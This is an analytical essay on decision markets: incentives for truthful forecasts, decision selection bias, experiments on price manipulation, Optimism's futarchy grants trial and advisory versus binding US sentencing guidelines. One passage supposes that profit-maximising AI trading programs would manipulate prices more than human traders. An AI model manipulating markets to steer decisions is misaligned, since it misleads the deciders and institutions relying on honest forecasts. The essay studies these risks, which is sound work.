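Chen and colleagues compare the decider to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions he is likely to pick, they will neglect the rest. If he might pick any question, and gives proportionately more weight to the ones he is less likely to pick, students have reason to prepare for all of them.

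This remedy has two drawbacks. The decider must occasionally take an option she believes is worse, and payments are very large when she takes an option that was unlikely to be selected. Suppose B has a 1 per cent chance of selection and the forecaster moves its price from 0.2 to 0.7. If the decider chooses B, the forecaster gains 55 points if B succeeds and loses 45 if B fails, compared with 0.55 and 0.45 in an ordinary market. Few people would accept that risk for an expected gain of 0.25 points.

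*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) applies the remedy to ordinary trading. If an option has a 5 per cent chance of being selected, a winning contract on it pays $20 instead of $1. Traders get no refund on contracts for rejected options, so they often lose small sums and occasionally win a large one.

A human veto can supply this randomness only if it gives the less favoured option some chance of being chosen. An official who can only block recommended projects gives the others no chance, so forecasters have no reason to be accurate about them. Even if she can choose freely, nobody knows her exact probability of choosing each option in a particular case. Suppose the organiser assumes she follows the market half the time when she really follows it 70 per cent of the time. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every score, so the lie still earns twice as much as the truth.

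Chen and colleagues allow the decider to wait until trading ends before she sets the probabilities. Forecasters need only trust that every option will have a chance of being chosen and that she will scale the scores correctly. An official could look at the final prices, decide to follow them with probability 0.9 and draw a random number. But in practice she uses her veto when she knows or suspects something about the project, so her choice depends on the facts that the forecasters are trying to predict. Correcting the scores for her average override rate can't remove that dependence.

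### Forecasters who care about the decision

The forecasters discussed so far want only a good score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a forecaster who also cares what the decider does. In its example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain looks likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback if she rents it.

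Suppose the mayor goes indoors if the forecast reaches 50 per cent, and the kickback is worth 0.04 on the quadratic scale. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 35 per cent loses only 0.0225 by reporting 50 per cent, so he lies. He does the same whenever his estimate is between 30 and 50 per cent. If the mayor treats the forecast as advice and reliance is 0.25, the lie is worth only 0.01 to him, and he lies only between 40 and 50 per cent. Discretion helps more here than in the previous example because everyone sees whether it rains, wherever the ceremony takes place, so the forecaster can't escape a bad score by changing the decision.

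Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which pays the expert an amount that cancels out his interest in the decision. In this example, the mayor could pay the forecaster an extra 0.04 whenever she chooses the park. He would then gain equally from either venue, so only the accuracy of his forecast would affect his reward. This would work even if the mayor ignored the forecast, because the payment depends on what she does. Boutilier notes that the expert does not need to know her policy in advance, as long as he can verify her decision afterwards.

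But the mayor has to know about the kickback. If she doesn't know its exact size, Boutilier can only bound how far the forecaster will misreport and how much the mayor will lose. If her payment leaves 0.01 of the kickback uncancelled, for example, the forecaster still lies when his estimate is between 40 and 50 per cent. Making the score four times as large would narrow that range to between 45 and 50 per cent. Boutilier suggests making the score especially sensitive near the point where the decision changes, where a small lie matters most.

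An institution might estimate a supplier's interest in a contract fairly well, but it will struggle to put a monetary value on the political preferences of a model's owner. In a market, it may also have to compensate every trader, including some who joined only because they have a stake in the decision.

### Avoiding the random choice

A decider with only one adviser can pay him a share of the results. If the adviser gets 1 per cent of whatever the chosen project earns, he wants the decider to choose the best project, so she can follow his recommendation every time. Chen and colleagues show that such payments can elicit the preferred action for a broad class of decision makers, without requiring them to choose at random. However, Wang and Pfeiffer point out in a later paper that nobody has worked out how to pay several advisers whose recommendations conflict.

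*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes asking forecasters to predict something the decider already knows. Suppose a company must choose between two product lines, and its manager has a private test result for one of them. In the paper's simulation, such a result is favourable two-thirds of the time for a product that will succeed and one-third of the time for one that will fail. A forecaster who gives that product a 90 per cent chance of success should therefore predict a favourable result with a probability of about 63 per cent. The manager scores the forecasts against her test result and then picks the product that looks best. Her choice no longer affects anyone's score, so forecasters gain nothing by influencing it.

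The rewards are weaker because the signal is only a rough guide to success. With these figures, a difference of 30 percentage points between two forecasts of success shrinks to 10 points between forecasts of the signal, and the expected gain from correcting a price falls to a ninth of its size. The manager can make up for this by paying more per point, provided her signal is independent of the forecasters' signals. If everyone has read the same misleading brochure, the forecasters can score well by predicting her mistake.

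If the manager has no signal of her own, she can give one adviser a share of the profit in return for his signal, or she can score two people's reports against each other and penalize blind agreement. Both methods fail if the people who supply the signals collude with the forecasters.

Wang and Pfeiffer tested the first version on software agents that learned from repeated rewards. The agents performed almost as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's information. Wang and Pfeiffer had previously trained agents on decision-market scores in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022). These results suggest that the theory can guide the training of artificial forecasters, but the agents were simple programs with independent signals. A panel of language models trained on much the same text would probably violate the independence assumption.

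### When honest prices give bad advice

Advisory markets have another problem, even if nobody lies. Traders expect the official to use information they don't have, and her choice will reveal some of it. The price of an option therefore reflects both the effect of choosing it and the circumstances in which she would choose it. Hanson calls this decision selection bias, and his slides for *Conditional Markets* already listed it among the problems of markets that advise on troop movements or the dismissal of a chief executive.

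The foundation, for example, must choose between a malaria and a tuberculosis programme. The malaria programme has a 55 per cent chance of meeting its target. The tuberculosis programme has a 70 per cent chance if the local health ministry lends its staff and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The ministry is equally likely to lend them or not, so the tuberculosis programme's overall chance is 40 per cent. The official will hear from the ministry after the market closes, and she will fund the tuberculosis programme only if the staff are available.

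Bets on tuberculosis therefore stand only if the ministry has agreed, and traders will pay 70 cents for a tuberculosis contract. Malaria contracts trade at 55 cents, so tuberculosis looks like the better programme. If the foundation's board sees these prices and orders the official to fund tuberculosis immediately, it gives up a 55 per cent chance of success for a 40 per cent one.

Traders may foresee that the board will sometimes intervene. If they expect it to do so one time in five, bets on tuberculosis stand in 60 per cent of all cases and pay out in 36 per cent of all cases, so the price is 36/60, or 60 cents. That is still higher than the price of bets on malaria, and the board still makes the wrong choice whenever it intervenes. The price is an accurate forecast of how tuberculosis programmes do when the foundation chooses them, but the board needs to know what would happen if it chose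 one now.

The official benefits from waiting. She gets a 70 per cent chance in half of cases and a 55 per cent chance in the other half, an average of 62.5 per cent. Her private information is valuable, and the bias is a side effect of using it.

The same mistake can occur without a market. Suppose a foundation trains an AI panel on its past programmes, and officials funded tuberculosis programmes only where they had secured staff. The panel will learn that such programmes succeed 70 per cent of the time, and will overestimate a new proposal's chance of success unless it is given information about whether staff are available. The more often people with private knowledge have used their veto, the more their choices shape the panel's training data.

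### Hanson's remedies

Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which speculators know only roughly how a company would do with and without its chief executive, while the decider knows exactly. The prices favour keeping the chief executive even though the company should dismiss him, given what the speculators know. Hanson designed this as a worst case and argues from other examples that the problem is rare.

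He suggests letting the market decide, or letting the people who decide trade in it. In the malaria example, a binding market that closes before the ministry replies would price tuberculosis at 40 cents, which would correctly lead to malaria being chosen. But the foundation would succeed 55 per cent of the time instead of 62.5, because the decision would be made without the ministry's information. Making the market binding would also restore the full incentive to misreport that Othman and Sandholm found.

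If the official trades after hearing from the ministry, she can move the tuberculosis price to either 70 or 10 cents, and the prices then show which programme is right. But she may have a reason to choose the wrong one. If the ministry refuses, she can sell tuberculosis contracts at 40 cents knowing they are worth 10, but she keeps the profit only if the foundation funds tuberculosis. If she funds malaria, the organiser cancels her trades. A decider who trades therefore needs a limit on her bets or someone else to check her decision.

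Hanson also recommends announcing when the decision will be made, measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before it. He suggests that a system for adopting proposals should randomly reject about 5 per cent of those it would otherwise accept, since randomly adopting bad proposals would cost more. Random rejection should improve the estimates for doing nothing, but he acknowledges that it can leave the estimates for adoption biased. If tuberculosis is the new proposal, its price stays at 70 cents, because the foundation still adopts it only when staff are available.

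Tossing a coin between the two programmes 5 per cent of the time would not help much either. If all bets on the chosen programme stood, the price of the tuberculosis programme would fall only from 70 to 68.5 cents. It would reach the correct price of 40 cents only if the organiser cancelled every bet except those in the randomly decided cases.

Bets on tuberculosis would then stand only once in 40 times, which makes manipulation cheap. In the earlier example of an automatic market maker, pushing a price from 50 to 80 cents cost a manipulator about $22 on average. Here the expected cost would fall to about 55 cents, although the price would still influence the official in the other 95 per cent of her decisions. Honest traders would also have only a fortieth of the usual incentive to correct the price. Multiplying the payouts by 40 would restore both that incentive and the expected cost of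 manipulation, but traders would have to risk far more money.

### Does the bias survive in a market that decides?

The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes an election in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whoever becomes president. A market conditional on the winner still shows different chances for the two candidates, because the election result is correlated with causes of an attack. The blogger Dynomight later argued that using the market's prices to make the decision does not solve this problem, because each trader still expects to learn something from what the others do.

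In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, which has a 59 per cent chance of being heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and pays $1 per contract for heads. If everyone will learn which way B lands before the market closes, an early bet on B will stand only if B lands heads. Traders should therefore pay almost $1 for a contract on B, even though A is more likely to land heads given what they currently know. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight's account of a real market on these coins, in which B's price rose far above A's and then corrected by the close.

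In another version, the market can close without warning, and there is an even chance that this happens before traders learn B's nature. If it does, B is leading and has a 59 per cent chance of heads. If traders learn B's nature first, bets on B stand only if it lands heads. Overall, bets on B stand in 79.5 per cent of cases and pay out in 59 per cent, so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents. If the market closes early, the organiser therefore flips B, priced at 74 cents, instead of A, priced at 60, even though A is slightly more likely to land heads.

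Hanson accepts that both prices are biased, but argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after the market sets a price and before somebody decides. An organiser who is unsure when to decide could run a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option alongside the two coins. The price of B would then no longer include the benefit of learning more later.

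An official with a veto creates this sequence whenever she reads the prices, makes her own enquiries and then decides. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for markets that decide than for markets that advise.

Other critics of futarchy think traders can create the bias among themselves. Suppose a government considers building a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The economy is equally likely to do well, which would put national welfare at 100, or badly, which would put it at 50. The bull would reduce welfare by 2 in either case. If traders believe the market is four times as likely to approve the bull in good times as in bad, they should value welfare at 88 if it approves and 60 if it rejects. The market would therefore approve the bull, even though average welfare would be 73 with it and 75 without it.

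The example assumes that approval and good times go together, but a real market would have to sustain that link. If the market approved every bull, traders could learn nothing about the economy from an approval. And a trader who pushed up the price of rejection with her own money would know that bad economic news had not caused the rise. Traders can go on believing in the link for longer if information is scattered among them and each suspects that the others know more. Unfortunately, an institution is most likely to want a market's advice when information is scattered like this.

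## What happened when people tried to manipulate advisory and deciding markets?

In theory, a trader with no stake in the decision can still profit from lying whenever prices influence which option an institution chooses. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people do this, and whether they do it less often when the decider doesn't always follow the market.

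The decider in the experiment was a computer program whose goal was to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and a market on each urn forecast the chance of drawing black. The traders knew what was in both urns. The researchers hired them through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and turned away nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules. Those who passed traded for eight rounds and earned about $2.50. Each trader traded alone in both markets against an automatic market maker, and her screen showed her expected earnings in each. Manipulating the markets paid, on average, five times as much as trading honestly.

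Each trader faced one of four decision rules. The third rule in the table represents a decider with a veto. It was more likely to choose the urn with the higher price, and this likelihood increased with the gap between the prices.

| How the program chose | Traders | Wrong urn had the higher price | Program took the wrong urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| Tossed a coin | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
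| Usually took the urn with the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the urn with the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Traders lied about as much under the third rule as under the fourth. In rounds where traders could profit from lying, the errors in the two prices added up to about 39 points under both rules, compared with 33 when the program drew from both urns. In rounds where they couldn't, errors were similar under all four rules, which suggests that the extra error was deliberate. Letting the program depart from the market didn't measurably reduce manipulation, and it nearly doubled the share of wrong choices.

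According to the paper's abstract, manipulation occurs only if the decision follows prices automatically or almost automatically. But the figures in the table imply a fairly loose link under the third rule. Prices pointed to the wrong urn only 21.5 per cent of the time, yet the program chose the wrong urn 40.2 per cent of the time. It can't have followed the market much more than two-thirds of the time, which puts reliance at about a third or lower. In the earlier example of a forecaster with two options, lying still earned twice as much as honesty at a reliance of 0.4, so theory would predict some lying here too, though less than under the binding rule. Perhaps the traders missed the difference because they didn't know exactly how likely the program was to go against them. A program that departs from prices at random is also a crude imitation of a person with a veto, who has reasons for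 rejecting advice.

### Does a second trader stop it?

Teschner and colleagues then put two traders in each pair of markets, so that each could profit by correcting the other's lies. This time they compared only the binding rule (94 people) and the coin toss (92 people). In rounds where lying could pay, prices were very slightly more accurate under the binding rule. The researchers concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation.

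That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The estimated difference was 0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so the true effect of the binding rule could be anywhere from about 10 points less error to 9 points more. That range includes the effect found with lone traders. A second trader probably makes manipulation harder, but this experiment is too small to show that it disappears.

The second trader also needs time to respond. Teschner and colleagues mention the American Civics Exchange, a market in political outcomes that froze its prices once a month and awarded prizes based on them. In the first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, too late for others to trade against them. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time on the final day.

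Most of the lone traders told the truth even though lying paid much better. The researchers knew exactly how to manipulate the market, but even they were tempted to trade honestly during trial runs, because pushing a price towards what one believes is a strong habit. A trading program trained only to maximise profit would not have this habit, so AI traders may well manipulate more than these people did.

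### Managers who could ignore the market

None of those traders cared which urn the program chose. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) gave some traders a large stake in the decision and left it to people who could ignore the prices.

The experiment had 14 sessions of 14 markets each, 196 in all, with eight traders and four managers in every session. Before each market, a computer picked one of three possible states of the world, X, Y or Z. If it picked Y, four traders learned that the state was not X and the other four that it was not Z, so they could identify the state only by combining their information. They traded three contracts, one for each state, and each contract paid 10 units if its state was the true one and nothing otherwise.

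The managers' only information was the price of every trade. Each then voted for one of three policies, one suited to each state, or for the status quo. The option with the most votes won, and a tie led to the status quo. The right policy earned each manager 400 units (£4 if the computer later picked that market for payment), a wrong one cost 400, and the status quo earned 100. Voting for a policy therefore made sense only if a manager was at least 62.5 per cent sure of the matching state.

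In 112 of the markets, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They earned 1,000 units if the managers adopted the policy for the state that the manipulators knew to be false, lost 400 if the managers adopted either of the other two policies, and earned 100 if the managers kept the status quo. In half of the sessions, everybody learned at the start of each market whether it contained manipulators. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only that each market had a 50% chance of containing them.

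| Market | Right state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price | Right policy adopted | Wrong policy adopted | Status quo kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| No manipulators, but nobody could be sure | 95% | 76% | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Manipulators, but the others could not be sure | 68% | 58% | 43% | 23% | 34% |

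Two traders out of eight could do this much damage by making a false state look as likely as the true one. Suppose Y is true and the manipulators know that X is false. In an honest market, all eight traders think Y is possible, but only four think X is, and only four think Z is. Y therefore trades at the highest price, and traders who notice this can infer that Y is true. If the manipulators keep buying X, its price rises to about the same level as Y's, and the four traders who know only that Z is false can't tell X from Y. A model in the paper predicts that manipulators can hide the true state this way but can't push the false state's price above the true one's. The managers nevertheless adopted the manipulators' favourite policy in about one manipulated market in five.

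Announcing the manipulators helped a little, because the other traders could then partly counteract them. Prices for the true state remained statistically distinguishable from prices for the false one. When the other traders could only suspect manipulation, the two sets of prices were not distinguishable.

Suspicion also did harm when there was no manipulation. In the second row of the table, prices were at least as informative as in the first. If a manager's vote had always decided the outcome, always voting for the option with the highest price would have earned an average of 374 units. The managers' actual votes would have earned 237 under the same condition, or 37 per cent less.

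### Why the veto did not deter the manipulators

The manipulators earned an average of 605 units per market when everyone knew about them and 667 when the others could only suspect them. Choo and colleagues compare these amounts with the 250 units a manipulator would have earned by doing nothing, but that figure assumes that the managers would then always have adopted the right policy. They didn't always do so even in markets without manipulators. If they had chosen as they did in such markets when nobody could be sure there was no manipulator, someone with a manipulator's stakes who broke even on trades would have earned about 388 units. By this measure, manipulating without an announcement was worth about 280 units, which is less than the published comparison suggests but still a large reward.

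Manipulation was also cheap. A manipulator's total earnings consisted of fixed pay, trading gains or losses, and the payoff from the adopted policy. The published averages imply that trading cost each manipulator only about 16 units per market when everyone knew and 28 when they did not. Manipulation can therefore pay even if the managers rely very little on the prices.

Manipulators could also benefit from the managers' veto. They lost 400 units if the managers adopted the right policy and gained 100 if the managers distrusted the market and kept the status quo. When the manipulators were unannounced, about a third of their gain from changing the decision came from managers keeping the status quo more often, and the rest came from managers adopting the false policy. An established supplier who wants to keep a rival out is in a similar position. It can preserve the status quo by making an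 official doubt a true recommendation, even if she never believes a false one.

The experiment had no binding version, but one can work out what would have happened at the same prices if the managers had been required to adopt the highest-priced policy.

| Average units per market from the adopted policy | Everyone knew of the manipulators | The others could not be sure |
|---|---|---|
| Each manager, free to choose | 143 | 113 |
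| Each manager, bound by the highest price | 200 | 143 |
| Each manipulator, managers free to choose | −29 | 45 |
| Each manipulator, managers bound by the highest price | at most −50 | at most 50 |

At these prices, the managers' freedom to choose cost them a good deal and made little difference to the manipulators. This is only a rough guide to the effect of a binding rule, because manipulators would probably have traded more aggressively if they had known that the highest price would determine the policy. The other traders might have resisted harder, since the right policy was worth 400 units to each of them too.

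The managers used their freedom badly because they had no evidence of their own to check the prices against. When they knew there were manipulators, 30 per cent of their votes went to a policy other than the one the market favoured. A manager who thinks the market is uninformative should instead vote for the status quo, since any particular policy is then more likely to be wrong than right. Choo and colleagues point out that caution can't explain these votes, because voting against the market is risky too. Keeping the status quo every time would have earned a manager 100 units, while individual votes in the manipulated markets were worth about 78. The committees did better than their members only because split votes often led to the status quo.

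When the highest price in a manipulated market was at least four times the second highest, it pointed to the right state in 25 of 28 cases, so the prices gave some indication of when to trust them. Managers seem to have noticed some of this. In the four sessions where manipulated prices were always right, they followed the market in at least 75 per cent of their votes, compared with between 34 and 69 per cent in the other ten. But in five of the 14 sessions, always following the manipulated markets would have earned less than keeping the status quo.

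These managers are in much the same position as an official who reads an AI panel's score and knows that applicants try to game it. A general warning may lead her to reject good advice along with bad. She would probably benefit more from seeing how much the models disagreed, or how well similar scores had predicted results. Choo and colleagues likewise suggest helping managers identify which markets deserve more trust.

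### Experiments with weaker and stronger manipulators

Two earlier experiments had found that markets resist manipulation. In the first, which Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders received a bonus that rose with the typical price of a contract. Everyone knew that these traders wanted a high price, so the others allowed for the bias and the manipulation did not affect accuracy. The experiment had no deciders, so it shows only how traders respond to manipulation.

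In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who had to forecast from the market's prices. The contract was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a hint that was right two times in three. The manipulators received a target value and earned more if more observers predicted it. They tried to move prices towards the target, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate than before.

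*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) kept the hints and the observers but made the manipulators much stronger. Eight ordinary traders had 300 units each. A manipulator had 1,200, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the true value of the contract. Only one manipulator was active at a time, and she was paid only for misleading the observers, however much she gained or lost by trading. The observers had to divide 100 units between the two possible values. She earned $6.25 for the round if they put half on the wrong value and $12.50 if they put everything on it.

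Prices then stopped being informative. Without manipulators, the average price in each round had a correlation of 0.69 with the best possible estimate from all eight hints. In a version where the ordinary traders simply had more money, the correlation was 0.59. With manipulators, it was 0.02. The observers did no better than guessing, and those with no experience of such markets did worse, since the outcomes they thought more likely were less likely to be true.

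These results come from one group of eight traders in each version of the experiment. Each group played 20 rounds, but rounds with the same people are not independent tests, and an unusually weak group could explain part of the failure. Prices were also unreliable without a manipulator, and were often above 50 when the hints pointed clearly to zero.

The three experiments differ in several ways at once, but those differences suggest why their results also differ. Manipulators in the 2006 and 2008 experiments paid for their own trading losses, which gave them a reason to hold back. They also acted in groups with a common goal, and Deck and colleagues point out that each member could leave the losing trades to the others. Neither reason applied to the lone, well-funded manipulator.

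How well manipulation works also depends on what the other traders know. If everyone expects a manipulator to push the price up by 10 points, they can subtract 10. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, the others knew only that a manipulator might be active and might want the price to go either way, so a simple correction wouldn't work. The markets in the experiment by Choo and colleagues fall between these cases. The manipulators bore their own losses but had a much larger prize to win, and the other traders never knew which false state the manipulators favoured. Separate contracts for each state made the market very accurate without manipulators, which may be why its prices still carried some information after an attack.

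Deck and colleagues found that manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70 per cent of the rounds in which they were active. The manipulators knew the true value and could profit from other traders' mistakes while making that value harder for others to judge. The ordinary traders lost an average of 9 per cent of their money in those rounds.

The manipulators left traces, however. They took part in 57 per cent of all trades but made only 22 per cent of the offers to buy or sell. The balance between offers to buy and offers to sell therefore remained informative even when the price no longer was, and the most successful observers used it. The number of trades also rose from about 16 per round to 26, which could alert observers to manipulation. Deck and colleagues raise the possibility that manipulators who knew observers were watching the offers might distort those too, but did not test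 it.

### Do manipulators attract people who correct them?

Hanson believes that the prospect of manipulation usually makes a market more accurate. In the Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he responds to the worry that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a climate market to weaken the case for clean energy laws. He argues that other people would profit from those losses, so traders who expect somebody to push the price away from the truth have a reason to find out what the truth is and trade on it.

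Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, put this argument into a model based on economist Albert Kyle's work. In Kyle's basic model, an informed trader hides her orders among those of people who trade for unrelated reasons. If the unrelated orders typically double in size, she can double her own without becoming easier to detect. Her expected profit doubles, and the price is as accurate as before. If information costs money, the larger profit also pays for more of it, so the price becomes more accurate.

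Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to be close to some target that other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on prices, because the other traders correct for it in advance. For example, if they expect a coal company to push a forecast down by 5 points, they will push it up by 5. Their remaining uncertainty about how hard the company will push acts like the unrelated orders in Kyle's model. The less predictable the manipulator is, the more an informed trader can earn, and accuracy can improve on average.

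Hanson claims only that prices are more accurate on average, over all the occasions on which somebody might try to manipulate them. He accepts that a manipulator can move the price on a given occasion. If the coal company pushes by 10 points when everyone expected 5, for example, the forecast ends up 5 points too low that day. A reader of the blog post asked how a market could resist a manipulator and still respond to an insider with real information, when the two look the same. The market can't do this for any single trade, so Hanson's claim offers limited reassurance to an official with one large decision to make.

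This defence had little chance to work in the experiments. Deck and colleagues used a fixed group of eight traders who couldn't buy more information. Their manipulators also usually made a trading profit, so there was nothing to attract a rival. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, the two manipulators' trading losses were worth only 5 to 9 units per market to each of the other six traders. Hanson calls his argument a reasonable presumption, not an absolute guarantee. It seems most convincing for a large market open to anyone, on a question that outsiders can investigate.

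This market mechanism doesn't apply to an ordinary AI panel. If an applicant fools three models that score grant proposals, nobody makes money by discovering it, and no fourth model joins the panel to profit from their mistakes. An institution could imitate the mechanism by paying outsiders to find manipulated recommendations, but it would have to fund the reward itself.

### A small push that lasts

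In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets to manipulate prices on Manifold, a website where users trade on politics, technology, sport and other topics. At the time, Manifold's currency could buy donations to charity but could not be turned back into cash. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly split 817 markets into three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. They avoided markets where moving the price this far would have cost more than about $2.

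Immediately afterwards, prices in the two manipulated groups were about 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. This effect shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, still more than half its original size.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which traders dislike risk and have limited money. In their main simulation, 11 traders hold beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and the price starts at 50. After an outsider pushes it to 55, some traders sell and others bet more heavily against the event. But each stops before the bet becomes too risky for them, so the price goes only about 40 per cent of the way back. If the traders also treat the price as evidence, it falls back less, and if they fully adopt the price as their own belief, it doesn't fall back at all.

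A small manipulation may last because it looks like information. In an earlier racetrack experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, the effect of large bets seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes, but the setting was different. Bettors there could see the result of the race shortly afterwards and may have agreed more closely on what the odds should be. Camerer also cancelled his bets before the race.

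The effect of manipulation on prices faded faster in some markets than in others. When the same question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, 47 per cent of the effect had faded after a week, compared with 23 per cent when it did not. In markets with more traders than the median, 33 per cent had faded, compared with 17 per cent in the rest. There was also a clear difference by recent trading. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets may explain part of the pattern. But it fits their model, in which traders correct a price faster when there are more of them and when they can consult another source.

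They repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, with 4-point price pushes that cost about $16 on average. Prices seemed to recover somewhat faster, but the sample was too small to be sure. Prices in the two groups still differed after six days, so the Manifold results probably don't depend on that site's unusual currency.

This evidence doesn't directly contradict Hanson and Oprea. The traders didn't know that anyone was manipulating these markets, so the prospect of profiting from a manipulator could not have attracted them. No institution had promised to act on the prices either, so the experiment can't compare advisory with binding markets. It does show that a distortion can outlast the period in which other traders might correct it. If a decider uses prices to rank options, a lasting error of 3 points matters only when two options are close together,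 but when many applicants compete for a few grants, some on either side of the cut-off will almost always be that close.

### Optimism's grants market

Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, used markets to award grants in 2025. A company called Butter ran a market for each of 22 projects, in which people forecast how much the deposits held by the project on Optimism and related networks would grow over 84 days. The five projects with the highest forecasts each won 100,000 of Optimism's own tokens. Optimism's usual committee, the Grants Council, separately chose five projects from the same list.

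The traders used play money. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters took part after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. When accounts are free and come with play money, one person can open many of them to influence a price. The published findings do not establish why the bots were there, and their operators may just as plausibly have wanted to collect possible rewards as to steer the grants.

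The forecasts were far too high. The market's forecasts had deposits growing by about $239 million in total for its five winners, but one reply to the findings puts the actual growth at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the market's first choice, had a forecast of $59 million and recorded no growth. Optimism suggests several reasons: traders lost nothing real by being wrong, the starting price may have anchored their forecasts, and some people may have bought contracts on a project to win it a grant.

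Only the last of these is manipulation, and Optimism has no direct evidence of it. Inflating every forecast by the same amount would not have changed which projects won, but inflating a single forecast could have, because the margin was tiny. Polynomial in fifth place and Silo in sixth both had a published forecast of $41.2 million, and only Polynomial received a grant from the market. Real tokens were at stake and traders could lose only play money, so a supporter of either project had a strong financial incentive to buy.

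Even so, deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. The two agreed on two projects. The difference came mainly from Balancer & Beets, which the market chose and the council ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two best performers and also the worst one. Optimism cautiously concludes that the market did at least as well as the council, judged by deposit growth.

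With three differing choices on each side, one lucky pick can decide the comparison. Deposits also rise and fall with the prices of the cryptocurrencies they are held in, regardless of what a grant achieves. In one of the replies, someone who had taken part in the council's vote said that the council was not working normally, complained of receiving little more than names on a spreadsheet, and reported leaving some voting slots blank. A reply on behalf of the organisers said that the council had been free to run its usual process. Whichever account is right, the council's ranking is a weak benchmark for what a well-informed committee would have chosen.

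Other cryptocurrency organisations have preferred markets that only advise. GnosisDAO, which governs the Gnosis network, began a nine-month advisory pilot in February 2026, and the trading service Velora also chose an advisory trial. Neither appears to have published results showing whether anyone tried to manipulate the prices or how often decision-makers followed them.

Even with those results, a comparison with Optimism would be weak evidence about the effect of bindingness. The organisations differ in what they decide, how much money is at stake and who trades. An organisation that expects manipulation may also choose an advisory market for that reason, which would make advisory markets look more vulnerable than they are. Decision selection bias can make forecasts misleading even when nobody is manipulating them. An organisation could separate these effects by randomly splitting a set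 of similar grants in half, with the same traders and prizes for both halves. The market would decide one half, and a committee could overrule it on the other.

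## What do criminal courts show about binding rules and advisory scores?

No court has randomly assigned whether a recommendation binds its judges, but American federal courts offer a better comparison than the grant markets do. Until 2005, federal judges had to follow a set of rules called the Sentencing Guidelines, with limited exceptions. That year, the Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. The minimum sentences that Congress has set for some crimes stayed binding, and *Legal Change and Sentencing Norms in the Wake of Booker* notes that drug trafficking cases are especially likely to fall under them. The same judges therefore work with both binding thresholds and thresholds they may disregard.

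The prosecutor is usually the person with a stake in the outcome. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, suggests that a prosecutor may want a long sentence because it can help their career, because they think it is right, or because the threat of it can secure a guilty plea. Pressing for a long sentence is part of the job, and it becomes manipulation only when the prosecutor stretches the facts to fit the rule.

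### From drug weight to months in prison

The Guidelines convert the facts of a crime into a number called the offence level. In a drug case, the level depends first on the weight of the drug, then on other facts such as the defendant's role. A table combines the level with the defendant's criminal record to give a sentencing range in months. Under the 2014 Guidelines, slightly less than 280 grams of crack cocaine gave level 28, and slightly more gave level 30. For someone with little or no record, the range started at 78 months for level 28 and 97 months for level 30.

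Since 2010, Congress has also required a sentence of at least ten years (120 months) for 280 grams or more, with exceptions mainly for defendants who cooperate with the government. Crossing that threshold raised the advisory starting point by 19 months, but the binding minimum brought the total increase to 42 months.

The *Online Appendix* (2022) to Tuttle's paper describes the case of Karen Johnson, whom a court found responsible for about 362 grams. The judge indicated that, if free to choose, he or she would go below the Guidelines range and impose less than 87 months. The range was only advisory, but a binding statute prevented the lower sentence, and Johnson got 120 months.

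While the Guidelines were binding, prosecutors could largely determine a sentence through the charges they filed and the plea bargains they struck, according to *Prosecutorial Discretion in the Post-Booker World* (2006). Booker took away some of that control by making the Guidelines advisory, but prosecutors could regain it by filing charges that carried mandatory minimum sentences, which still bound judges.

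### What changed after Booker

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used the random assignment of cases to judges and found that sentencing differences between judges doubled once the Guidelines became advisory. Judges on the whole still follow the Guidelines closely, so reliance on them fell by different amounts in different courtrooms, and a defendant's sentence came to depend more on which judge heard the case.

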